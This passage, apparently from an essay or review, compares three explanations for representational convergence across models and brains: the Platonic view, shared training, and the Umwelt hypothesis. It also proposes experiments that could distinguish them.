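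The Platonic explanation is that any system that learns enough about the world will represent the world's structure. This would explain why language and vision models agree even though they share no images or architecture-specific filters. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the same explanation to brains, reasoning that if scale and better training push models towards representing reality, and brains represent the same reality, then those factors should also make models more similar to brains.

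A less ambitious explanation is that models agree because people build them alike. Many vision models learn from ImageNet or from overlapping collections of web photographs, and most use one of a few architectures. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers may favour designs that imitate human abilities and suit the available hardware. The 162-model study found that no single factor of this kind explained the universal dimensions, which is some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. But nearly all such models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and comparing those models with one another can't show what effect this has.

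Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a third explanation. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, can't see red, but they see ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which help them find food. The hypothesis is that a system's representations depend on its constraints, such as an organism's senses, goals and energy supply, or a network's data, architecture and objective. Systems should therefore form similar representations where their constraints overlap. The mouse neurons that resemble high-low frequency detectors would fit this account, because mice and image classifiers both have to find the boundaries of objects, but they would fit the Platonic account equally well.

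The two accounts differ more clearly on the representations that systems don't share. Bosch and colleagues argue that many of these differences are systematic and useful, whereas the Platonic view, as they interpret it, treats them as noise or incomplete learning. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three, but neither visual system is an incomplete version of the other. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Bosch and colleagues also suggest that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not develop human representations.

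This is a good objection to the claim that every capable system converges on one representation, but Huh and colleagues defend a weaker claim. They accept that systems with different information or narrow tasks may not converge. The Umwelt hypothesis is too flexible unless researchers specify the constraints before they compare the systems, because it can otherwise explain any agreement by overlapping constraints and any disagreement by different ones.

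The explanations do predict different results in suitable experiments:

- **Structure in the world.** Train models on data with no common source, using different architectures but inputs that carry the same information. If agreement keeps growing with scale, including on fine distinctions and in large samples, that would favour the Platonic explanation.
- **Shared training.** Vary the overlap in data and the similarity of architecture separately. If agreement follows that overlap and disappears without it, even among very capable models, common training is the better explanation.
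- **Different needs.** Give models the same images but different goals, and predict in advance which features each will need. If those differences appear, help each model with its own goal and persist as the models grow, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis.

The existing results don't clearly support any of these explanations. People couldn't interpret most of the model-specific dimensions in the 162-model study, as one might expect if they were noise, but a dimension that people can't interpret may still be useful to the model. Removing such dimensions and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

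The networks trained on S5 learned different matrix families from different seeds, although they had the same task and architecture. This result fits neither side of the dispute about differences, because the networks solved the task almost perfectly, so the differences were not errors, and the shared task gave them no different requirements to adapt to. Some of the variation between large models may be equally arbitrary. An experiment on the effects of goals or data therefore has to train networks from several seeds under each condition and count only the differences between conditions that exceed those between seeds.
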